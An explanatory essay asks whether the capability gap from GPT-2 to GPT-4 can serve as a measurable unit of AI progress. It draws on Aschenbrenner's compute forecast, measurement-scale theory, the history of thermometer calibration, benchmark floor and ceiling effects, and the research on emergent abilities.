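# Is the jump from one GPT generation to the next a well-defined unit of AI progress?

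## What is the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump, and how has it been used as a unit?

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are language models that the American company OpenAI released in 2019, 2020 and 2023. A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-2 could write a few mostly coherent paragraphs, while GPT-4 could pass a simulated bar exam. Forecasters have since used the gap between those two models as a unit of progress. They work out what it took to cross the gap once, then ask when the field will cross another gap of the same size, which assumes that the size of the gap can be measured.

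### How developers build and measure these models

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they run it over an enormous amount of text and keep adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next token. This produces a base model, which continues text but does little else reliably. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. For GPT-4 it included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and developers train it to give the kind of answer those people prefer.

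The standard score for pretraining is the loss, measured on text the model hasn't seen. At each position, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average penalty, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gave it one tenth. No model can predict text perfectly, so the lowest possible loss is above zero.

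Loss falls predictably as training compute rises. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one such operation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives loss as L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute, b is negative and c is the floor on loss. OpenAI's researchers fitted this curve to much smaller models and, shortly after GPT-4's training began, used it to predict the model's final loss accurately.

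Compute totals are so large that people mostly compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold rise is two OOMs and a threefold rise is about half of one. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* gives the example of a twelve-foot Tyrannosaurus, which is less than one OOM taller than a two-foot rooster.

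### The three models

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI initially withheld it for fear of misuse and released it after the smaller versions, with the post *GPT-2 1.5B release*. People were surprised that the model could do tasks it hadn't been trained for. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested it on CoQA, a reading test with questions about supplied documents. It scored 55 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, equalling or beating three of the four older systems in their comparison without using any of the test's roughly 127,000 training examples. Without a document to consult, it answered only 4% of the items on a test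 of general facts correctly.

GPT-3 was largely the same thing made bigger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Instead of training it further for particular tasks, the researchers put worked examples, typically 10 to 100, before each question and let the model continue the pattern. It scored 85 on CoQA. It got all two-digit sums right, 80% of three-digit sums, and about 10% of five-digit sums. People could barely tell its short news articles from human ones, guessing right 52% of the time. But it almost never recovered a word that was spelled backwards.

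OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so every public figure for either is an outside estimate. It did publish exam results. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of human candidates on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5, an intermediate model, had scored around the 10th. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4%, up from GPT-3.5's 70.0%. It did poorly on some other tests, earning 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, solving 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles, and ranking below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. It also still made up facts.

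### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the gap to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He used the term to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he thought it "strikingly plausible" that such systems would exist by 2027.

He takes what impressed people about each model when it was new and matches it to the age at which a child would have impressed them in the same way. Then he counts what went into the models, using compute estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

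| Model | Stage in Aschenbrenner's comparison | Estimated training compute | Rise over the model before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | preschooler | about 4 × 10^21 FLOP | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | elementary schooler | about 3 × 10^23 FLOP | about 2 OOMs |
| GPT-4 (2023) | smart high-schooler | 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP | about 1.5 to 2 OOMs |

Raw compute therefore rose by 3.5 to 4 OOMs. Aschenbrenner also counts better methods. If a new method reaches the old performance with a tenth of the compute, he counts it as one more OOM of *effective* compute, meaning the compute that the older method would have needed for the same result. He estimates that better methods added 1 to 2 OOMs. The long-run trend of half an OOM a year would give 2 over four years, but perhaps only two years of progress should count, which would give 1, because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI finished pretraining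 GPT-4 in 2022. The two ranges add up to a jump of 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute.

Aschenbrenner leaves a third ingredient, which he calls "unhobbling," out of the sum. It covers changes that release ability a model already has, such as RLHF, letting the model reason step by step before it answers, or giving it tools. He thinks these gains are huge. In one of his examples, the evaluation group METR tested systems built on the same GPT-4 base model. The base model alone succeeded on 5% of METR's tasks, compared with 20% after the original post-training and nearly 40% with later post-training and tools. He admits that it is hard to put such gains on the same scale as compute, and says only that they are of roughly similar magnitude.

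Between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, he expects 2 to 3 more OOMs from raw compute and 1 to 3 from better methods, for a total of 3 to 6. His best guess is about 5, a 100,000-fold increase. (The annual trends he opens with, half an OOM from each source, would give 4.) He also expects more unhobbling, which would turn chatbots into agents that can work on a project by themselves for weeks. Since the inputs of 2019 to 2023 would roughly repeat, he concludes that the field should expect "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized qualitative jump". A second jump of that size, starting from the level of a smart high-schooler, would likely produce a model that outperforms people with PhDs in their own fields.

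Every step of the argument before the last concerns inputs. The last step infers "another" jump in ability from them. Even if all his compute figures are right and the field adds five OOMs by the end of 2027, the forecast could still fail, because five OOMs on top of GPT-4 might improve ability less than five OOMs on top of GPT-2 did, though they might also improve it more. A child can grow seventy centimetres between the ages of four and seventeen but won't grow another seventy by thirty. The inference holds only if equal inputs produce equal jumps from any starting point, and if the original jump has a size that later ones can be compared with.

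The New Atlantis restates the case as two expectations, that another five OOMs are possible by 2027 and that they will bring "a comparable increase in the capabilities of the AI". One can check the first against chips, budgets and published methods, but it is much less obvious what one would check the second against.

Aschenbrenner offers some support for it. He writes that models improve predictably with each OOM, and that the improvement shows up in test results as well as in loss, usually once one finds "the right log-log graph". His example is OpenAI's work on GPT-4's coding ability, where a smooth curve runs across six OOMs of compute. This is evidence that progress does not simply stop, but it is weaker evidence about the size of jumps. The curve covers a subset of problems from one test of short Python programs, and OpenAI adds that some capabilities remain hard to predict. A steady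 line on a graph of log pass rates also does not show how far apart a preschooler and a high-schooler would be on it.

Unhobbling is a further difficulty because, unlike the increase in compute, it is not the same change each time. It turned a base model into a chatbot in the first jump, and is supposed to turn a chatbot into something like a remote employee in the second. These steps may be similar in size, but Aschenbrenner gives no measurement that would show it.

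He hedges a good deal. He calls the comparison with human intelligence "difficult and flawed", says that one can extrapolate only "roughly, qualitatively", and warns that progress could stall if developers run out of text to train on. His low estimate of 3 OOMs is also about thirty times smaller than the low estimate for the original jump, so even by his own numbers a full repeat is a central guess, not a certainty.

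### Loose and strict uses

The loose use of the jump, as a reminder of how much AI can change, survives all of these doubts. "Remember how bad GPT-2 was, and that it was only four years before GPT-4" is a sound reminder to anyone who assumes that AI will look much the same in four years' time, even if no number could express the difference between the models. In the strict use, the jump is a quantity that people add to the present state of the art, halve, or divide by a number of years to get a speed. Aschenbrenner shifts from the loose use to the strict one. His account of what the old models could and could not do is a good reminder, but his "GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized" jump by 2027 adds the jump to the present state of the art as a quantity.

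Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* distinguishes more clearly between compute and ability. Epoch examined whether electricity, chips, data and communication delays would allow training runs to keep growing, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Such a model would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeds GPT-2, about 10,000-fold. This comparison is precise and sound as a statement about compute. Epoch is more careful about ability, saying only that the world "might" see advances as drastic as those between 2019 and 2023. Its unit is also smaller than Aschenbrenner's, at four orders of magnitude against his 4.5 to 6, because it leaves out gains from better methods.

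OpenAI's version numbers have carried a similar meaning. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in a talk at the University of Tokyo that each GPT number used to be "very close to 100x", according to excerpts in the forum post *We're doing this new project called Stargate*. A speaker in OpenAI's video about training GPT-4.5, partly transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, also calls a hundredfold increment for each major number a "convention". Two such steps make 10,000, which is Epoch AI's figure for GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 fits as a half step, since it had ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. Tenfold is one order of magnitude, and a hundredfold is two.

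Under that convention, a generational jump is well defined, but only as an amount of compute. In 2025 the generation number became a poor guide even to compute, because OpenAI probably used less of it to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In the same talk, Altman tied the convention to ability only loosely, with "a major new emergent thing" at each step. But he then used the numbers to indicate ability, saying that reasoning models were reaching results on many tests that OpenAI would once have expected only around GPT-6. He said they did so at much smaller sizes, though they had not improved at everything.

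The strictest use of a generational jump as a unit is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It combines results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. The score has no natural unit, so the paper suggests reading it in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so one jump is 1.05 points, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a jump above GPT-4. The paper also expresses its forecast in jumps. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year, so three more years at that rate would add about 1.65 points, which the paper translates into three jumps the size of GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or two the size of GPT-4o to GPT-5.

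Here the jump is a quantity, and one jump can be converted into another, like feet into metres. But Ho and colleagues point out that if someone is told a future system will be two GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps better than today's best, it is still unclear what tasks that system could do. They are also unsure how far to trust anyone's sense of the distance between two models. They therefore also translate their scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human.

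## What would make a jump between models a proper unit?

Thermometer makers once marked the level of liquid in a tube placed in melting ice, marked it again in boiling water, and called the distance between the marks 100 degrees. Forecasters who call the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4 one jump are doing much the same thing. But two marks alone don't determine where 50 degrees is, or how hot something must be to be another 100 degrees above boiling.

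### What each kind of scale allows

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to find out whether anyone can measure human sensation. Its members were still disagreeing in 1940, mostly about what "measurement" means. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that measurement is any assignment of numbers to things by a consistent rule. He distinguished several kinds by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information.

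| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Statements it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any swap of labels | A and B are the same, or different | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | A is above B | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | the gap from A to B equals the gap from C to D, or is twice as large | Celsius, calendar dates |
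| Ratio | multiplying by a positive number | A is twice B | length, weight |

The philosopher Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, gives examples of the errors people make when they infer more from a scale than it supports. A place at 20 °C is not twice as hot as one at 10 °C, because the ratio changes when the same temperatures are given in Fahrenheit, as 68 and 50. Equal differences stay equal, since each step of 10 °C is a step of 18 °F.

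On an ordinal scale, the sizes of the gaps have no meaning either. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which others. A group of minerals ranked 2, 3 and 4 has the same average as a group ranked 3, 3 and 3. Replacing every rank *x* with 2^*x* preserves the order, but the first group then averages 9.3 and the second 8. If the scratching test is all anyone knows, neither set of numbers is better, so whether the groups are "equally hard on average" depends on which numbers are used.

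"GPT-4 is better than GPT-2" needs only an ordinal scale. "Another jump of the same size" and "half a jump" need an interval scale, because they compare the sizes of gaps at different points on the scale. They don't need a ratio scale, so it doesn't matter that nobody knows what zero capability would be.

### How thermometers got equal degrees

The earliest instruments for comparing temperatures, which historians call thermoscopes, showed only that one thing was hotter than another. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that makers graduated them by standards "kept by each particular Workman, without any agreement or reference to one another", as quoted in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name. Fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, let makers who had never met mark the same 0 and the same 100.

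They still didn't agree in between. The NYU notes give these readings for three thermometers, each filled with a different liquid and placed together in the same surroundings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three instruments agree exactly at freezing and boiling, but mercury and water differ in between. The middle row is halfway from freezing to boiling on the mercury scale and about a quarter of the way on the water scale. The lowest 25 mercury degrees correspond to 5 water degrees, and the highest 25 correspond to 43.

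People had no independent way to check which liquid was right. To test whether mercury expands evenly with temperature, they would have had to know the temperature already, and thermometers were the only way to know it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people choose a standard. Realists about measurement think that quantities like temperature have a structure that doesn't depend on people's choices, but even if they are right, we can't tell what that structure is from the readings in the table.

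Jean-André De Luc tried to get round the problem in 1772 by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating how hot the mixture must be. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. Mercury came closest, but he had assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which the chemist John Dalton later disputed.

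Henri Victor Regnault used a less demanding test in the 1840s, checking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 354.0 and another, made of a different glass, read 360.5. Air thermometers agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340 degrees, even when he filled them with air at different densities.

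Regnault had found a dependable instrument, but its degrees were not necessarily equal. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called the air scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference" in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848). He wanted a scale on which "all degrees have the same value", and he derived it from the theory of heat engines, which produce work by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one. Sadi Carnot had argued that the most work a perfect engine can produce from a given quantity of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance is inside. Thomson therefore defined a degree so that one unit of heat passing down one degree would yield the same work anywhere on the scale. He kept 0 and 100 where they were. A reading of 200 on the air thermometer came out at about 180 on his scale, so the second hundred air degrees equalled only about 80 of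 his.

In 1854 he changed the definition. On his second scale, the ancestor of today's kelvins, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in at the higher one to the heat it gives off at the lower one. The later NYU notes on Chang's book show how the two scales are related. On the second scale, a unit of heat passing down a small step d*T* yields work of *J*·d*T*/*T*, where *J* converts heat into work. Steps that yield equal work, which were equal steps on the 1848 scale, are therefore equal *proportional* steps on the 1854 scale. On the first scale, going from 200 to 400 kelvins is as large a step as going from 400 to 800, while on the second it is half as large.

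So even a perfect engine did not determine a single temperature scale. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) explains that any temperature scale can be renumbered in any way that keeps the order. Kelvin picked the numbering that made the theory simplest. With it, the share of heat that a perfect engine turns into work is 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁, where *T*₁ is the hotter temperature and *T*₂ the colder. Mareš (2016), in *Do we know what the temperature is?*, points out that fixed points in general yield only an order, however many there are. Turning that order into a quantity takes a further criterion, which for temperature was a law connecting it to heat and work.

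This took a long time, and people used thermometers throughout. Chang describes it as a series of rounds in which crude instruments helped to build better ones. Regnault used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer. If nobody has a proper unit of AI capability yet, that doesn't show there can't be one.

### Four tests

The thermometer's history suggests four things to ask of any yardstick for the jump.

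1. **Are the endpoints fixed?** Ice melts at the same temperature in every workshop, given the same pressure. "GPT-4" is a less exact label, since OpenAI kept revising the model. When Epoch AI compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, it could not find scores for the original March 2023 release on three of its tests. It used a version from June 2023 for two of them and a more heavily changed one from April 2024 for the third, so the gains it reports are loose lower bounds.

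2. **Is it one quantity?** Two instruments that measure the same thing should at least put things in the same order. Water fails even this near 4 °C, as Mareš notes, because it shrinks as it warms to that point and then expands, so one level can mean two temperatures. Some concepts may be too many-sided for any single number. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt put poverty and the quality of PhD programmes in this group, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Psychologists have a long-running version of the dispute. Joel Michell accuses them of assuming that mental attributes are quantities without testing it, while Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that a statistical model of test answers is itself a test, because it can fail to fit.

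3. **Are equal steps equal wherever they fall?** This was Thomson's demand. Epoch AI admits that its own comparison doesn't meet it. It counts percentage points, although going from 90% to 95% on a test is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%.

4. **Can someone else measure a new model with it?** Metrologists, the specialists who maintain units, require that all parties agree on a common unit and have access to it, according to *Proper Measurement is "Universally Reproducible"*. One forecaster's memory of how impressive GPT-2 felt in 2019 is closer to the private standards Halley complained about.

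### One pair of jumps, several sizes

The equal-steps test is the easiest to underrate, because a measure can have good numbers and still fail it. Epoch AI reports that the time horizon, measured in human working time, grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If GPT-3's horizon is 1, GPT-4's is 36 and GPT-5's is 900.

| How one counts the jump | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Second jump compared with first |
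|---|---|---|---|
| By difference | 35 | 864 | about 25 times as large |
| By difference of square roots | 5 | 24 | about 5 times as large |
| By ratio, in orders of magnitude | 1.56 | 1.40 | about 0.9 times as large |

Progress slowed very slightly between the two generations if measured by ratio, but sped up sharply if measured by difference. A square root scale, which nobody has proposed, would keep the models in the same order and fit the data exactly as well as the other two.

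We can't tell from the horizons alone how much *ability* it takes to get from 1 minute to 36, compared with getting from 36 to 900. Working time is a ratio scale, so the second gain is larger in minutes, at 864 against 35. But the height of a mercury column in millimetres is on a ratio scale too, and this never showed that equal rises in the column were equal rises in temperature.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether a jump is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose someone predicts that the model after GPT-5 will be one more GPT-3-to-GPT-4 jump ahead. The new model's horizon would be 32,400 by ratio but 935 by difference, and most people would call the second result no progress at all.

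One reason to prefer ratios is that they turn the history into a roughly straight line, since Epoch AI notes that both gains fit the longer-term trend, which is exponential. Thomson also chose the numbering that gave the simplest law, but his law held for every perfect engine, while a trend over calendar time depends partly on how much developers spend each year. And an employer who wants to know how much work a model can take over in one go has a decent reason to count hours rather than ratios.

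### Could a looser unit be good enough?

People get a lot of use out of scales that would fail these tests. Schools average letter grades, though nobody has shown that the step from D to C equals the step from B to A. Each whole-number step in earthquake magnitude means a tenfold increase in the size of the recorded waves and about 32 times the energy, but no fixed increase in damage. The scale is still a good way to tell the public how big an earthquake was.

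Psychologists constantly took averages on ordinal scales, and Stevens himself granted the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results. He added that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson go further and object to his classification of scales, which they think ignores decades of developments in data analysis.

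Larroulet Philippi explains that the loose practice can work because researchers usually know something about the gaps on their scales. They may know that no step is three or more times as large as any other, which rules out many of the renumberings that would overturn their conclusions. Mohs, for example, believed that the steps on his hardness scale were not wildly different in size, apart from the last one, and later measurements largely proved him right. Such a scale is more than ordinal but less than interval, and some comparisons of averages on it are sound.

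This is a good reply, but it only helps someone who can limit how unequal the steps are. If later jumps could be at most three times larger or smaller in ability than they look, "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump" would be a rough but real forecast. The time-horizon figures allow a much wider range, with the second jump anywhere from slightly smaller than the first to 25 times as large.

Without such a limit, the jump still supports claims about order. It can show that a new model is beyond GPT-4, or that progress has stopped. It also allows one comparison of size: the gap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 must be larger than the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because the first includes the second. It can't support the strict use, which is doing arithmetic with the jump, because renumbering the scale changes the answers even when the models stay the same.

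## Why can no single test measure the whole jump?

Comparing the scores of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the same test can't measure the whole jump, because every test has a limited range. A teacher who gives a calculus exam to both six-year-olds and undergraduates won't learn which six-year-olds are ahead of the others, and if she switches to adding single digits, the test will be too easy to distinguish between the undergraduates.

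### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when a test is too hard to show any difference between two models, and a ceiling effect when it is too easy. Ho and colleagues give an example of each. GPT-2 and its predecessor, GPT, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, a test of common sense about what pronouns refer to.

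MMLU, a test across 57 subjects, offers four answers to each question, so its floor is about 25%, the score expected from random guessing. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test and reported scores for four sizes of GPT-3. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, while the full model, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%. The MMLU scores show almost no change between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, but on HellaSwag, an easier test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, small models were already well above chance and improved more steadily with size.

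Even the full GPT-3 still scored near chance on some MMLU subjects. It got 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, where guessing among the four options would average 25%. Small gains near that level are also hard to detect, because the smallest subjects have about 100 test questions, and guessing on 100 questions typically gives a score about 4 points above or below 25%.

A test's ceiling is often below 100% because some of its questions are faulty. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) examines this problem subject by subject. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 95%. To score higher, a model would have to match some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it had seen them in training.

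### The S-shaped curve

Between the floor and the ceiling, scores tend to rise along an S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues write it as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The steepness, α, depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing nearly all to passing nearly all of them.

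Some data support the curve. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model solves a problem by writing a Python function that passes all the researchers' tests. For models trained on code, the share of problems solved rose along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of model size increased.

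Three imaginary models have capabilities of 0, 3 and 6, so the two jumps between them are equal. Each model takes an easy test and a hard one, both with α = 2.

| Test | C = 0 | C = 3 | C = 6 | First jump | Second jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (D = 1) | 12% | 98% | 100% | 86 points | 2 points |
| Hard (D = 5) | 0% | 2% | 88% | 2 points | 86 points |

Even if both tests were run correctly, someone who saw only the easy test's results would conclude that progress nearly stopped after the middle model, while someone who saw only the hard test's results would conclude that it had barely begun by then.

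A single test that covers the whole range is mathematically possible. With D = 3 and a much gentler slope, α = 0.5, the three models would score 18%, 50% and 82%. Such a test would need some questions that GPT-2 sometimes got right, some that GPT-4 usually got wrong, and many of intermediate difficulty. Test makers rarely have a reason to write one, since they mostly want to distinguish between the models available at the time. Ho and colleagues observe that the best models score near the maximum on most tests within years or even months.

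### What the three models scored

The real scores look much like the imaginary ones.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (reading, out of 100) | 55, no worked examples | 85, worked examples | not reported | 30 | at most 15 |
| MMLU | 32.4%, after extra training | 43.9%, up to 5 worked examples | 86.4%, 5 worked examples | 11.5 | 42.5 |
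| HumanEval | near 0%, judging by similar models | 0%, no worked examples | 67.0%, no worked examples | about 0 | 67 |

The CoQA scores come from Radford and colleagues for GPT-2 and Brown and colleagues for GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues reported both models' MMLU scores, Chen and colleagues reported their HumanEval scores, and OpenAI reported GPT-4's scores on those two tests. OpenAI's table of GPT-4 results leaves out CoQA, but GPT-4 could have gained at most 15 points over GPT-3 there. So on CoQA, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was at least twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while on HumanEval all of the improvement came from the second jump.

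Later models left little room for improvement on these tests. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public list of results, gives o3 93% on MMLU and the smaller o4-mini 99% on HumanEval, both without worked examples. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% on MMLU, so a second gain of 42.5 points is impossible, however good the next model is. Near the maximum score, even the ranking of models becomes unreliable. On HumanEval, the same list gives GPT-4o 90% and o3 88% at its highest reasoning setting, although o3 is far ahead in Ho and colleagues' combined scores.

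Some entries in the table are also less comparable than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-2 extra training on multiple-choice questions, including some of MMLU's own. It then outscored the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than eight times its size but had no such training. Without the extra training, GPT-2 would probably have scored about 25%, and the first jump on MMLU would be about 19 points instead of 11.5.

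Chen and colleagues list no HumanEval score for GPT-2, only near-zero results for comparable GPT models. HumanEval scores also depend on training on code, not just on general ability. A model with 300 million parameters, trained on code, solved 13% of the problems, while GPT-3, which is almost 600 times larger, solved none. Some of the 67 points may therefore come from more training on code.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-Fathom*, removed one source of confusion by running GPT-3 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 themselves, with the same settings for both. The jump still came out at very different sizes:

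| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage) | 53.6% | 78.6% | 25 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.0% | 38.6% | 39 |
| MMLU | 34.3% | 83.7% | 49 |
| HumanEval | 0.0% | 66.3% | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 22.8% | 92.4% | 70 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 12.1% | 92.1% | 80 |

GPT-3 scored 22.8% on HellaSwag in Zheng and colleagues' tests but 79.3% in Brown and colleagues', mostly because the researchers collected the answers differently. Brown and colleagues took the continuation to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Zheng and colleagues let the model write freely and then looked for an answer in the text, so a base model that rambled instead of naming an option got no credit. They argue, reasonably, that following instructions is an important ability in itself. But the jump on HellaSwag is 70 points by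 their method and only 16 from Brown and colleagues' figure to OpenAI's 95.3% for GPT-4. On LAMBADA, mixing the two sources would make GPT-4 look worse than GPT-3, at 78.6% against 86.4%.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If a score stays at its minimum and then rises sharply, the ability itself may have appeared suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and concludes that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. If this is true of the coding ability that HumanEval tests, GPT-3 scored zero because it lacked that ability, and part of the jump to GPT-4 has no counterpart in earlier progress.

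Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of this suddenness comes from how the tests are scored. If a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^5. As *p* rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. But the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so the second gain looks about three times as large as the first.

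They tested the idea by having four models from the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they marked whole answers right or wrong, performance on the longer answers rose sharply at the largest size. When they instead counted how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the same answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models, which had seemed to score zero, got some answers entirely right.

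"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Of its 39 preferred scoring methods, at most 5 showed any sign of abilities appearing suddenly as models grew. Over 92% of the cases in an earlier hand-made catalogue came from two all-or-nothing methods, one for multiple choice and one that requires an exact match with the right answer. The researchers also produced an apparent jump where nobody had reported one. Small image models got steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but appeared to leap forward when the researchers counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

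This is strong evidence that scoring can create a leap, and it fits arithmetic very well. It doesn't show that scoring creates every leap, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it does. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the explanation on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, C-Eval, using copies of models saved partway through training. It tracked accuracy, the probability the model assigned to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options. All three began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain threshold. Smoother scores therefore don't remove the flat stretch on MMLU, because a model that can't tell the four options apart gives each about 25%.

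Studies of small models also suggest that some leaps are more than a product of how ability is scored. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in the random seed used in training. On sums of unfamiliar length, their results fell into two clusters, even with a continuous score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed abruptly together. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of score explains some sudden abilities but not all. However, much of the evidence for real leaps comes from tracking individual models during training, and such leaps may not appear between finished models of different sizes.

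*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a practical objection to smooth scores, arguing that people often care about the all-or-nothing result and that researchers may pick the smooth measure only after seeing the leap. A program with one wrong character may be useless to the person who asked for it, and there is no obvious way to give partial credit for code.

Letting the model try each problem many times partly gets around this. Chen and colleagues estimated that their largest code model had a 90% chance of solving one HumanEval problem on a single try, 17% for another and 0.5% for a third, so a single try would nearly always count the third as a failure. A version of the model with further training solved 37.7% of the problems with one try each and 77.5% with 100 tries each.

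Allowing more tries at each problem lets the coding test HumanEval measure weaker models, but only down to a point. GPT models of a few billion parameters or fewer, without special training on code, stayed near 0% even with 100 tries. When OpenAI predicted GPT-4's HumanEval results from smaller models, it left out the 15 hardest problems because very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. Nobody can tell from HumanEval how far GPT-2 was below the lowest level the test can measure, or how much of that distance GPT-3 made up.

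### Percentage points or log-odds?

Epoch AI worries that equal gains in percentage points may not be equally hard. A standard remedy is to compare log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of questions a model gets right. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the model's errors and adds 0.20 to the log-odds. Going from 90% to 95% removes half of its errors and adds 0.75, almost four times as much.

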